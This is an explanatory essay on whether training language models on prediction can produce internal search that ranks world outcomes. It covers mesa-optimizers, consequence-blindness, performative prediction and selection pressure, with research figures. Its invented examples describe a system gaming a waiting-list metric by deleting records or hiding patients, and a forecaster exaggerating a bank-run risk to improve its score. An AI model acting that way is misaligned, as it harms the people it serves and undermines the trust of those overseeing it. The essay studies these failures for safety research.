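# Can training on prediction or imitation produce a model that searches over world outcomes?

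## What would it mean for a text predictor to rank consequences?

A large language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model gives high probability to what people actually wrote next, across an enormous body of writing. Most chatbots and coding assistants began this way, though developers then train them further by other methods. In this first stage, developers score the model only on how well its probabilities fit the text people wrote, not on what would happen if somebody acted on its words.

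AI safety researchers disagree about what training on prediction or imitation can produce. Some argue that a good enough predictor could come to contain a search that ranks consequences, meaning it predicts the effect on the world of each of several possible actions and selects the action with the best effect. This worries them because it leads to loophole-seeking, where the model satisfies the letter of a goal or rule in a way its author did not want, then finds another such way when the author forbids the first. Others expect learned shortcuts, or planning only about the model's own text. The two sides disagree partly about the facts of training and network design, and partly about what "search" means.

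### How training scores a predictor

Language models work on tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives vocabulary sizes of about 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Next-token prediction is training that raises the probability a model gives to each token that actually came next, given the tokens before it.

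Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write this score down exactly. Let p be a prefix, such as a question, and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on the tokens of the true response. Let θ stand for the model's internal numbers, its parameters. Training looks for the θ that maximizes

J(θ) = average over the data of Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability the model gives to the true token at position i. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A probability of 0.5 on the true token contributes about −0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 contributes about −4.6, and certainty contributes 0, the best possible value.

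During training, the tokens to the right of the bar are always the true ones, whatever the model would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which" and the model would have written "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". At the next position, training still gives the model "Canberra" and scores its prediction of the token that follows.

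A trained model generates text without a true response to follow. The program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a procedure called autoregressive inference. Small errors then add up. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens exceeds 86%. The model was trained only to continue true text, but now it must continue text that contains its own mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the pitfalls of teacher forcing.

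In imitation learning, developers record a demonstrator, such as a driver, and train a model to give high probability to the recorded action in each recorded situation. Text prediction is the special case where the demonstrator is whoever wrote the text and every token is an action. The score rewards matching the record, so if the driver hit a pothole, a model that would have steered around it scores worse at that moment than one that would have hit it too.

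### What a network computes in one pass

Most current language models use a network design called the transformer. One run of it, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the procedure in a few lines of pseudocode. The program looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token (8,192 numbers in Llama 3 70B), adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and sends all the vectors through a stack of layers.

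Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, the program computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token's vector. It compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" in "The dog barked because it was hungry" can include information from the vector for "dog". A mask sets the weight on later tokens to zero so that, during training, the program cannot use the token it is learning to predict. The other part, a feed-forward network, transforms each position's vector separately. Each part adds its result to its input vector. After the last layer, the program turns each final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, and a function called softmax converts those scores into probabilities.

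A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question gets as many as an easy one. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), a forum post from two researchers then at the AI company Conjecture, points out that this caps how many steps a search can take in sequence during a single prediction. Layers also do not share parameters, so if an algorithm needs the same subroutine three times in a row, training has to build it separately in three places. A model can get around the cap by writing intermediate results into its output and reading them back on later passes, but the cap still applies within each pass.

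### Being optimized and optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the usual vocabulary for this debate. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, policies, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A route planner is an optimizer under this definition, and so is the learning algorithm that trains a network, since it searches through possible parameter values.

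A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle reliably because a person went through possible designs and chose one that worked. The cap itself runs no algorithm, so it is not an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues put ordinary image classifiers in the same class. Training reduced their error, but a classifier does not in general search for anything when it labels a picture. Good results alone therefore don't show that something is an optimizer, because that depends on its internal structure.

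A trained network could nevertheless run a search of its own, which would make it a second optimizer alongside the learning algorithm. The learning algorithm is called the base optimizer, and the score it improves is the base objective, which for a text predictor is the J(θ) above. A trained network that runs an optimization process is called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the score it uses in its search is its mesa-objective. Developers choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever internal score happened to produce good performance in training.

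The goal a model learns can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that had learned to reach something red would skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

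The 2019 paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network, such as a text predictor, is one. In a footnote, its authors explain that they ultimately worry about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. A network might search by a criterion that changes with every prompt, and so have no lasting goal. It might also push steadily toward one outcome without comparing alternatives.

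*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), a reply to the mesa-optimizer paper, takes up this last possibility. Demski separates selection, which tries out many explicit options and keeps the best, from control, which steers along the single path it actually takes. Thermostats and plants are controllers. A guided missile may even have a simple model of where its target is and still follow fixed formulas, in which case it has no "goal" in the 2019 sense. Demski thinks a powerful controller of this sort could do serious harm, though not through an explicitly planned betrayal. On this view, search is one of several ways to steer toward an outcome, and a particularly worrying one.

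### Four kinds of computation

The 2019 definition does not specify what the internal search scores. This matters a lot for a text predictor, because a network can compare candidates that are not actions in the world. Four kinds of computation are easy to confuse.

Stored heuristics are learned shortcuts from input to output that don't compare candidates by outcome. In an example from Bachmann and Nagarajan, a prompt lists the links of a small network in which several separate paths run outward from one start node, and the model must write out the path to a named goal. After the first step, the model can get every token right by finding the one listed link that leads on from the node just written. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Heuristics can be far more elaborate, but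 in all of them the work of finding good answers was done during training, which is known as amortized optimization.

A predictor might also fit a model to the text in its context. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5, 3 → 7 and then "10 →", it may work out during the forward pass that doubling and adding one explains the examples, which gives 21. If it does so by reducing its error on the examples step by step, it may well be running an optimization process. But that process would score rules by how well they fit text that is already there.

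A network may also plan its own later text. For example, it helps to choose the rhyme word of a couplet's second line before starting that line. Researchers call this latent planning when an internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to produce that word or idea and also shapes the text leading up to it. The first step in the path puzzle needs similar planning, because the right branch depends on where the branch ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers and Mamba, a rival design, both failed at that step. Under teacher forcing, the cheat solved all the other steps, which left little signal for learning the hard one. In some settings, training the model to predict several tokens at once without seeing the true ones fixed this. So a network can in principle plan ahead in text, but next-token training does not guarantee that it will.

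The remaining kind, ranking actions by their outcomes in the world, is the only one that ranks consequences. It requires candidate actions, a prediction of what each would do outside the text, a score for those predicted effects, and a choice that depends on the score. A predictor can have the first two without the others. For example, when asked, it may correctly describe what would happen if a hospital lost its records, but that knowledge may not affect what it recommends.

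### An invented case: the clinic's waiting list

In a hypothetical example, a clinic has 400 names on its waiting list, and the manager asks an AI system for a plan to shorten it. Four plans are available. The system could be a consequence-ranker, which scores each plan by the predicted length of the list (lower is better), or a predictor of human advice, trained on what consultants and administrators have written in reply to such requests.

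| Plan | Predicted length of the list | Probability from the predictor of human advice |
|---|---|---|
| Run extra sessions | 320 | about 0.60 |
| Phone patients to audit who still needs an appointment | 300 | about 0.38 |
| Move patients to a second list that nobody counts | 90 | about 0.02 |
| Delete the records | 0 | almost 0 |

The consequence-ranker picks deletion. When the manager forbids that, it picks the uncounted list. It picks the phone audit only after the manager has banned both.

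The manager wanted patients treated, but the score counted only the names on the list. List length looked like a fair measure because the plans a sensible administrator would think of shorten the list by treating patients. A search for the lowest number ends up at extreme plans, which shorten it in other ways. Banning one of these plans leaves the scoring rule unchanged, so the next-best plan is likely to be another trick. A more inventive search would find still more, such as turning away new referrals or making the joining form impossible to complete, and each would need its own rule. Hubinger and colleagues describe the general danger as "extremal actions" outside a system's intended behavior, and they worry most about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures carry over to the real world.

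The predictor, by contrast, does not move on to the next trick when the same options are banned. It recommends extra sessions about 60 times in 100. Banning deletion has no visible effect because deletion had almost no probability to begin with. Banning the uncounted list frees up 0.02 of probability, and if that spreads in proportion, extra sessions rise to about 0.61 and the audit to about 0.39.

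A text predictor can still do harm without ranking consequences. About 20 in 1,000 conversations would contain advice to hide patients on an uncounted list, because some of the people it learned from gave such advice. A prompt that reads like a memo from a manager who falsifies records would raise that share. But the share depends on what people write, so how well the trick works affects it only to the extent that it influenced their writing.

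We can't tell the two systems apart from a single answer. If deletion and the uncounted list are both forbidden, either system could recommend phoning the patients. We learn more by changing the forecasts and seeing how the recommendations change. Suppose only deletion is forbidden, and new staff mean that extra sessions would cut the list to 60. The consequence-ranker switches to extra sessions from the uncounted list, which was forecast to cut it to 90. The predictor changes its recommendation only as much as human advisers would have.

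### The dispute over what counts as search

The clinic's search was easy to recognize because a table listed four plans with a number beside each. A trained network is unlikely to show its search so clearly. NicholasKees and janus report that when they asked whether an actual system was doing search, they realized they did not understand the question. Most people agree that standard algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search, which game programs use to explore possible continuations, count as search. People disagree about natural selection and gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains networks.

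A strong chess player sees groups of pieces as single units and may start from a threat that any good plan must answer, without listing whole plans. A network that worked this way would contain no list of complete plans for a researcher to find. Researchers often use probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way), but probes can mislead. A probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network may be detecting the number of pieces on the board, and even a correct detection does not show that the network uses the information.

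Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, a follow-up written mostly in 2022, is more pessimistic. One can describe even a thermostat as searching over the two options "up" and "down". A forward pass has a limited number of steps, so a network can only approximate an open-ended search, and it must use heuristics to do so, which means search and heuristics are not opposites. Hudson lists ten substeps that searches combine in various ways, including generating, evaluating, merging and eliminating options. Hudson calls a definition broad enough to cover all these searches useless for finding search in a network, and suggests looking for individual substeps instead. Hudson also doubts the payoff, because many processes that deserve the name "search" would have no consistent objective, so finding one would not reveal the model's goal.

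These objections are strong against sorting networks into searchers and non-searchers, but weaker against the narrower notion of consequence-ranking. If a pile of heuristics reliably settles on the plan with the lowest predicted list length, and on the next lowest when the manager says no, the clinic has the same problem whether or not that counts as search. The important question is whether predicted effects on the world determine the choice. Researchers can in principle test this with a causal intervention, by changing the activations that encode a plan's predicted effect and observing whether the recommendation changes.

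## Does next-token training reward a model for the effects of its output?

When the training text is a fixed record of what people wrote, the training score does not push a network toward ranking the consequences of its output. The output doesn't change the record, so only better prediction can improve the score. Training does reward a different kind of forethought, in which computation at one word helps predict later words. The argument about consequences assumes the record is fixed, which becomes less certain as models' own writing enters the text that developers collect.

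### Why the true probabilities cost least

The log loss is the negative of J(θ), the training score defined earlier, so lower is better. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, so a token's loss is 1 bit if the model gave it probability 1/2 and 3 bits if the model gave it probability 1/8.

Suppose that after a certain prefix people write token A in a share p of cases and token B in the rest, and that the model gives A the probability q. Its average cost is

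C(q) = −p log₂ q − (1 − p) log₂(1 − q)

Raising q makes A cheaper and B more expensive. The two effects balance where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), and the only solution is q = p. With any number of possible tokens, the average cost splits into two sums:

cost = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ) + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The left-hand sum is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and no model can reduce it. The right-hand sum is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. Losses add up over a text, so a model with the true probabilities at every position also has the lowest total loss.

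A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the logarithmic rule is strictly proper and that it equals the loss in language-model training with the sign flipped.

### A cheap continuation that training cannot reach

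Suppose people wrote a collection of two-token notes, 60% of them starting with A and 40% with B. After A, eight tokens are equally common, so even a perfect predictor has an average loss of 3 bits on the second token. After B, the second token is always the same, so a perfect predictor has zero loss on it.

An accurate model has an average loss of 0.97 bits on the first token and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 bits on the second, or 2.77 in total. A model that gives B a probability of 0.9 in order to reach the easy continuation has an average loss of 2.05 bits on the first token, because A still appears in 60% of the notes and now adds 3.32 bits each time. Its average loss on the second token is still 1.8 bits, because teacher forcing supplies the true first token regardless of the probability the model gave it.

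The result changes if the model's own first token goes into the note and the second token follows as before:

| Probability the model gives B | Average cost on the human notes (bits) | Average cost if the model writes the first token (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (accurate) | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 3.85 | 0.77 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0 |

On human-written notes, favoring B only makes the model wrong more often. But when the model writes the first token, favoring B makes the notes easier to predict, and the best strategy is always to write B.

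*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a forum post, calls training on existing text consequence-blind. The text is fixed before the model predicts anything, so the right prediction depends only on how likely each token is to appear there, not on the effects of making the prediction. According to the post, one of the most common confusions on the subject is between predicting accurately and steering toward text that is easy to predict.

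A consequence-blind model can still write a harmful plan, just as the clinic's predictor sometimes produced advice to hide patients. If the model continues an ambitious person's letter with a bid for power, then according to the post, the plan is meant to gain power for the character in the text, not for the model.

### What the score does reward

Because attention moves information between positions, the cost of predicting the ninth token depends partly on what the network computed at the third, and training adjusts that earlier computation to bring the later cost down. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit. Let θᵢ be the parameters as the network uses them at position i (in practice every position has the same ones), and let ℓⱼ be the cost at position j. The gradient, which tells the learning algorithm how to change the parameters,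 is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at position i. The terms with j > i, which Wu and colleagues call off-diagonal, shape the computation at position i to improve predictions at later positions.

Next-token training is often called "myopic", but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three meanings of the term. A cognitively myopic model doesn't consider the future at all. Training doesn't favor this, because considering the future often helps with the present. Predicting the next move in a chess record, for example, takes some idea of how the opponent would reply. A value-myopic model optimizes only the accuracy of its next prediction. Training works against this too, because the loss on later tokens also shapes the computation at earlier ones. After "The Eiffel Tower", a model can predict the likely next word "is" without knowing where the tower stands,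 but models begin retrieving its location at that point anyway, and can use it to answer a later question. The training score is myopic only in the third sense, consequence-blindness, which means that it doesn't reward a model for the effects of its output.

A commenter on the post offered a small model that shows how training can reward a network for passing useful information internally without rewarding it for passing information through its output. One component, f, reads an input x and produces an internal vector. A second, g₁, uses the vector to predict a number z₁. A third, g₂, uses the vector and the true z₁ to predict z₂. Let z₁ be the x-th Fibonacci number and z₂ the next one, so that for x = 10 they are 55 and 89, and suppose g₂ is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers itself. It could still get 89 by adding 55 to the previous number, 34. g₁ could try to pass along the 34 by writing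 55.0000000000034, but training would remove the extra digits because they make g₁ less accurate and g₂ never sees them, since it receives the true 55. But f is trained on both predictions, so it can learn to put 34 into the internal vector. It may even lose some accuracy on z₁ to make room.

### How much preparation do trained models do?

Before 2024, several studies had shown that probes on a model's activations at the current token can recover tokens further ahead. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes features for later use even though they don't help predict the next token. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be the ones that later positions need, so the model helps later predictions without making the current one worse.

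To tell them apart, they trained models with the off-diagonal terms removed. In this myopic training, later positions can still read earlier vectors, but training no longer shapes those vectors for later use. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between a myopic and an ordinary model, and it shows how much pre-caching lowered the loss.

The first experiment used an artificial task that calls for preparation. At each step the model receives a random number x and a coin flip. On tails it repeats x. On heads it must return the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A model that computes each sine when the number arrives only has to add them up later, whereas a model that waits has to compute ten sines in a single layer. When heads came up 1% of the time, about 90% of the sines were never needed, yet ordinary two-layer transformers learned to compute them anyway. The ordinary models'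 error was below 0.1 for every probability of heads tested, while the myopic models' error ranged from 0.97 to 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26.

The results were different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that could not see earlier tokens. Myopic training therefore lost about 6% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens. They also trained a model that read the normal model's vectors for earlier tokens and could use all its own computation to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the normal model's loss on the next token by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of the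 look-ahead in models of this size.

Wu and colleagues tested the Pythia family of open models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with size from 70 million upward. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same pattern from informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures. We can't infer from either result how large the gap would be in a current frontier model, because the Pythia runs started from checkpoints that had already been through normal training, and 64 tokens leave little room for long preparation.

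Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. Part of the difference may come from the method. Wu and colleagues let the weights that produce keys and values be updated based on how later positions use them, while the 2026 version blocks those updates as well. Pre-caching did not seem to matter for grammar, since probes for parts of speech did about as well on myopic models, but it did contribute to a feature that tracked how far into the story a word came.

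Rofin and colleagues also identified a route that the 2024 paper had left out, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the network tends to compute it at others too. They trained a model on records of the board game Othello and examined squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. The model represented these squares less well than the others, but better than chance. The training signal for them came from pre-caching and circuit sharing, with no detectable contribution from predicting the next move. So if a network represents information it doesn't need for the next token, that is weak evidence that training rewarded forethought at that position.

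Their test on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 supports the breadcrumbs explanation. They removed internal features one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features that mattered mostly for later predictions, and so looked pre-cached, often had to do with code. But when they trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, it relied less on those features than on the ones that served the next token directly. This is good evidence about short-range look-ahead in a small model, but a linear map over a few tokens could easily miss a plan for a rhyme or an argument.

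Whatever the balance in larger models, pre-caching helps the network predict text that somebody has already written. It moves information forward inside the network but does not reward the model for changing the later text.

### When the text depends on the model

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast does not affect the event being forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy in 1956. Economists had worried about the assumption earlier. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) reports that Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was forecasting. Researchers now call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. A traffic forecast can make itself wrong by sending drivers to another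 road, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Zillow's house price estimates, which affect sale prices.

For a language model, let D(θ) be the text that comes into being when people use a model with parameters θ. If developers then score the model on that text, its average cost is

L(θ) = average over texts x from D(θ) of ℓ(x; θ)

A change in the parameters θ can lower this loss either by predicting the text better or by shifting the text distribution D(θ) toward text that is easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call the second effect auto-induced distributional shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their standard example is a news recommender that predicts clicks. It can improve its predictions by learning its users' tastes or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

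Ordinary training takes the collected text as given and never calculates how D would change with θ. Krueger and colleagues would call the incentive to influence the text present but hidden, because the behavior would improve the score but the learning algorithm would not find it even with unlimited capacity and training. So training on text that earlier models influenced does not automatically break consequence-blindness. If a developer collects a snapshot of the web and fits a model to it once, the snapshot stays the same whatever the new model predicts. Problems start when there is a loop, in which a model's output affects the data used for later training.

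Suppose the model from the two-token example writes every new note, and its developers repeatedly retrain it on those notes. If it learns perfectly each time, the share of A stays at 60%. But if an error raises the share to 70%, later perfect retraining would preserve that share too. Human notes help correct the error. If half of each new collection comes from people, who use A 60% of the time, the share falls from 70% to 65% after one retraining and to 62.5% after the next.

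Suppose the model writes all the notes, readers delete half of those that begin with A because they find them confusing, and the model is retrained on the rest. The share of A falls from 60% to 43%, then 27%, then 16%. Over the three rounds the notes become easier to predict, as they would if the model were steering, although no training step rewarded it for the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the general process, in which optimizing a model alternates with a shift in the data once the model is in use, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds retraining on the shifted data. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* leaves open how this affects what a language model learns about itself, and notes that nobody quite knows what a model should output when it is predicting its own behavior.

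Krueger and colleagues found in an experiment that adding a layer of selection to training can expose a hidden incentive. Their learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. A learner trained by plain gradient descent did not exploit this. The researchers then trained a population of learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to guess high got easier data later, and so were copied. Large populations often ended up sacrificing accuracy on the current step to make later predictions easier, even though the loss function had not changed.

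A simulated news recommender showed the same tendency. Selection improved its accuracy sooner, but also sped up changes in its users' interests and in the mix of users. The extra shift appeared only at accuracies above 60%, so the incentive did not seem to affect weaker recommenders. A language-model developer would create a similar loop by releasing several versions, collecting the text that followed each release, and keeping the version that best predicted the text that followed its own release. Comparing versions on a fixed set of human text would not create this loop.

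Even without selection, a learner that generates its own data can pick up the effects of its actions through correlations in that data. In another of their tests, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a point on the next turn. The agent learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. The researchers counted only the immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. In three of five runs, it instead kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, because its current move usually matched its last one and cooperation therefore tended to coincide with the rewards of earlier cooperation.

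**Self-fulfilling predictions.** Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the number, and the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p counts as honest here if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, meaning that the true probability of a run equals p once the forecast is made. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% meet this standard. Under log loss, the 10% and 90% forecasts each have an expected loss of 0.47 bits, and the 60% forecast has an expected loss of 0.97 bits. The lowest expected loss, 0.36 bits, comes from a dishonest forecast of about 97%, which makes the true probability about 94%. A forecaster that minimized its expected loss and took its own influence into account would therefore exaggerate the danger and help cause the run.

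The paper proves that such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule. It also proves that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate once it has influenced the outcome. In the paper's simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

Ordinary training ignores the effect of the model's predictions on outcomes. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, find that the forecaster ends up at a fixed point if the learning algorithm treats the outcome as given and blocks any gradient through the prediction's effect on it. Repeated retraining on observed outcomes has a similar result. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% leads to a true probability of 47.6%, which becomes the next forecast, and so on down to 10%. A forecast that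 starts at 70% climbs to 90%. In the second case, the model publishes a forecast that makes a bank run very likely, even though training never rewarded it for causing one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, concludes more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

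### Proposed remedies

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's influence goes to the next. This brought behavior close to normal in most of their simple tests, but with ten learners and very frequent selection, the unwanted behavior still appeared up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also did not work well in the news simulation.

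Another approach changes the scoring rule. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models a setting with audits and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for two outcomes and limited influence, some rules make the best forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so these rules are unlikely to carry over directly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* explores having the forecaster give probabilities that depend on further conditions instead of a single number.

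Developers could also try to keep the text fixed by excluding anything a model wrote. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* doubts that this would be enough, because generated text drifts away from human text and, in the author's experience, larger models start to write as though they know they are language models. One commenter asked for a reproducible demonstration of this behavior and argued that training on human text should penalize such statements, while others reported seeing the same thing but could not share the outputs. The post also considers adding more model-written text to shape what a model expects of systems like itself.

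The post likens consequence-blind training to a counterfactual oracle, a proposed question-answering system that its operators score only when nobody reads the answer, so the score can't depend on what the answer caused. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train only on text from before its release. The model can't have influenced that text, but earlier models could have. Text that predates all of those models avoids this problem but becomes more outdated every year.

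## Why might a predictor learn to search anyway?

On a fixed record, steering the world can't improve a predictor's score. But the score depends only on how accurate the predictions are, not on how the network computes them, so training would favor networks that compare options internally if doing so improved accuracy. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a task is varied enough, it is easier to build one general search than to learn a good response to every case. Other researchers argue that because people plan what they write, a model that predicts their text well may need to plan internally too.

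### Doing the work in training or at run time

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) measures optimization power in bits, where one bit halves a set of possibilities. If a task has 1,024 possible policies and only one works, any method that reliably finds it has to supply 10 bits. Training can supply them by selecting a network whose responses are already finely tuned, or the trained network can supply them each time it runs, by searching for a good action in the case at hand.

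A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a model doesn't need to search to play it well. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for rules like that, and in 2019 the best programs for these games used a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. The paper acknowledges that heuristics had the advantage for many networks of the time, because developers spent vastly more computation on training a network than on running it. Search becomes more useful when cases vary widely. A heuristic has to work in every case the network might encounter, whereas a search only has to find a good answer for the current one, and it can start on a completely new case immediately.

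Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model with four quantities:

- N is the number of different situations, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- P is the number of bits that training supplies in total, roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the number of bits that the trained network supplies by its own search in each situation.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can search that well.

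Training spends f(x) on building the search and has P − f(x) left for tuning the network's responses directly. It has to divide that remainder among N situations, so each one gets (P − f(x))/N. The search doesn't have to be divided, because the network runs it afresh each time and applies all x bits to the situation in front of it. The best amount of search is therefore

x* = argmax over x of (P − f(x))/N + x

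where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression largest, and f(x) cannot exceed P.

The paper doesn't give a formula for f. If, for example, f(x) = x² and P = 100, a 5-bit search uses 25 bits of training and a 10-bit search uses all 100.

| Situations (N) | Total bits per situation without search | Best x | Total with the best x | Total if x cannot exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.25 | 100.25 |
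| 10 | 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2.1 |

With ten situations, the best network gets 7.5 bits per situation from tuning and 5 from search, a modest gain over tuning alone. With a thousand, tuning adds almost nothing, and the best result comes from using all the bits of training to build the search. With N situations, an extra bit of search is worth building if it takes fewer than N bits of training, so a larger N justifies a search that takes more training to build.

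The last column matters for transformers because their fixed number of layers caps x for each prediction. Hubinger and colleagues note that x must have some maximum in any network, since computing power is limited. Under a cap of 2 bits, search still provides nearly all of the total when N is 1,000. But 2.1 bits narrows the possibilities only to about a quarter of the original number. With the cap, there is still an incentive to build a search, but the search is weak.

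### How well the model fits text

The assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy is false for text, because spelling, grammar and common facts carry over from one document to the next. Suppose a tenth of what training tunes applies everywhere and the rest is specific to one situation. With N = 1,000, one bit of tuning adds about 0.1 bits in every situation instead of 0.001. The best x falls from 10 to about 5, and the total with search is 12.6, compared with 10.1 without it. A thousand situations with that much overlap are equivalent to about ten with no overlap.

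N is also hard to define for text. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that its definition is vague, because one can divide an environment into situations at several levels. Almost no page of text repeats another word for word, yet most pages belong to a limited number of genres and share a grammar. Search therefore looks attractive if N counts pages, but heuristics look sufficient if it counts genres.

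Another assumption in the model is that f doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that an optimization algorithm looks much the same whatever environment it runs in. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this can't be exactly right. It is doubtful for text, because a search needs ways to generate and score candidates, and these are different for chess moves, rhymes and steps in a proof. Suppose f grows in proportion to the number of situations, with f(x) = Nx²/10, which equals the earlier f when N is 10. With N = 1,000, x can be at most 1, and the total is 1 bit instead of 10.

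Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so it tunes the network mostly for common kinds of passage. If ten kinds made up 90% of the text, a network could learn good heuristics for those ten, handle the others badly and still score well on average. Any advantage from search would be mostly on the rare passages, which contribute little to the average.

The formula also doesn't specify what the search compares. A bit of optimization power could be used to choose among actions by their effects or among guesses about the next word. For a text predictor, only choosing among guesses directly improves the score. So even if the argument succeeds, it only gives us reason to expect some kind of internal search, and we would need a further argument to show that the search would rank consequences.

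### What else pushes toward search or away from it

Hubinger and colleagues list several other features of tasks and training methods that should make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. They don't estimate the size of these effects, and they say it is unclear how strongly realistic training methods would favor mesa-optimizers.

A predictor might learn to search because a search procedure can be more compact than a long list of answers. Training tends to produce simple networks, partly because of explicit penalties on complexity and partly because neural networks fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones. A list of every turn in the route through one long maze may take more space than a program that solves any maze, so a strong enough preference for compactness could produce a general maze solver from training on a single maze. Similarly, a short procedure could account for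 thousands of recorded chess games or worked sums. But much of what a text predictor has to know, such as people's dates of birth, can't be worked out by searching, so compression gives search no advantage there.

The breadth of the task is another reason a predictor might learn to search. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many systems, each on a narrow task. A general text predictor is close to the opposite, a single system trained on a very broad task.

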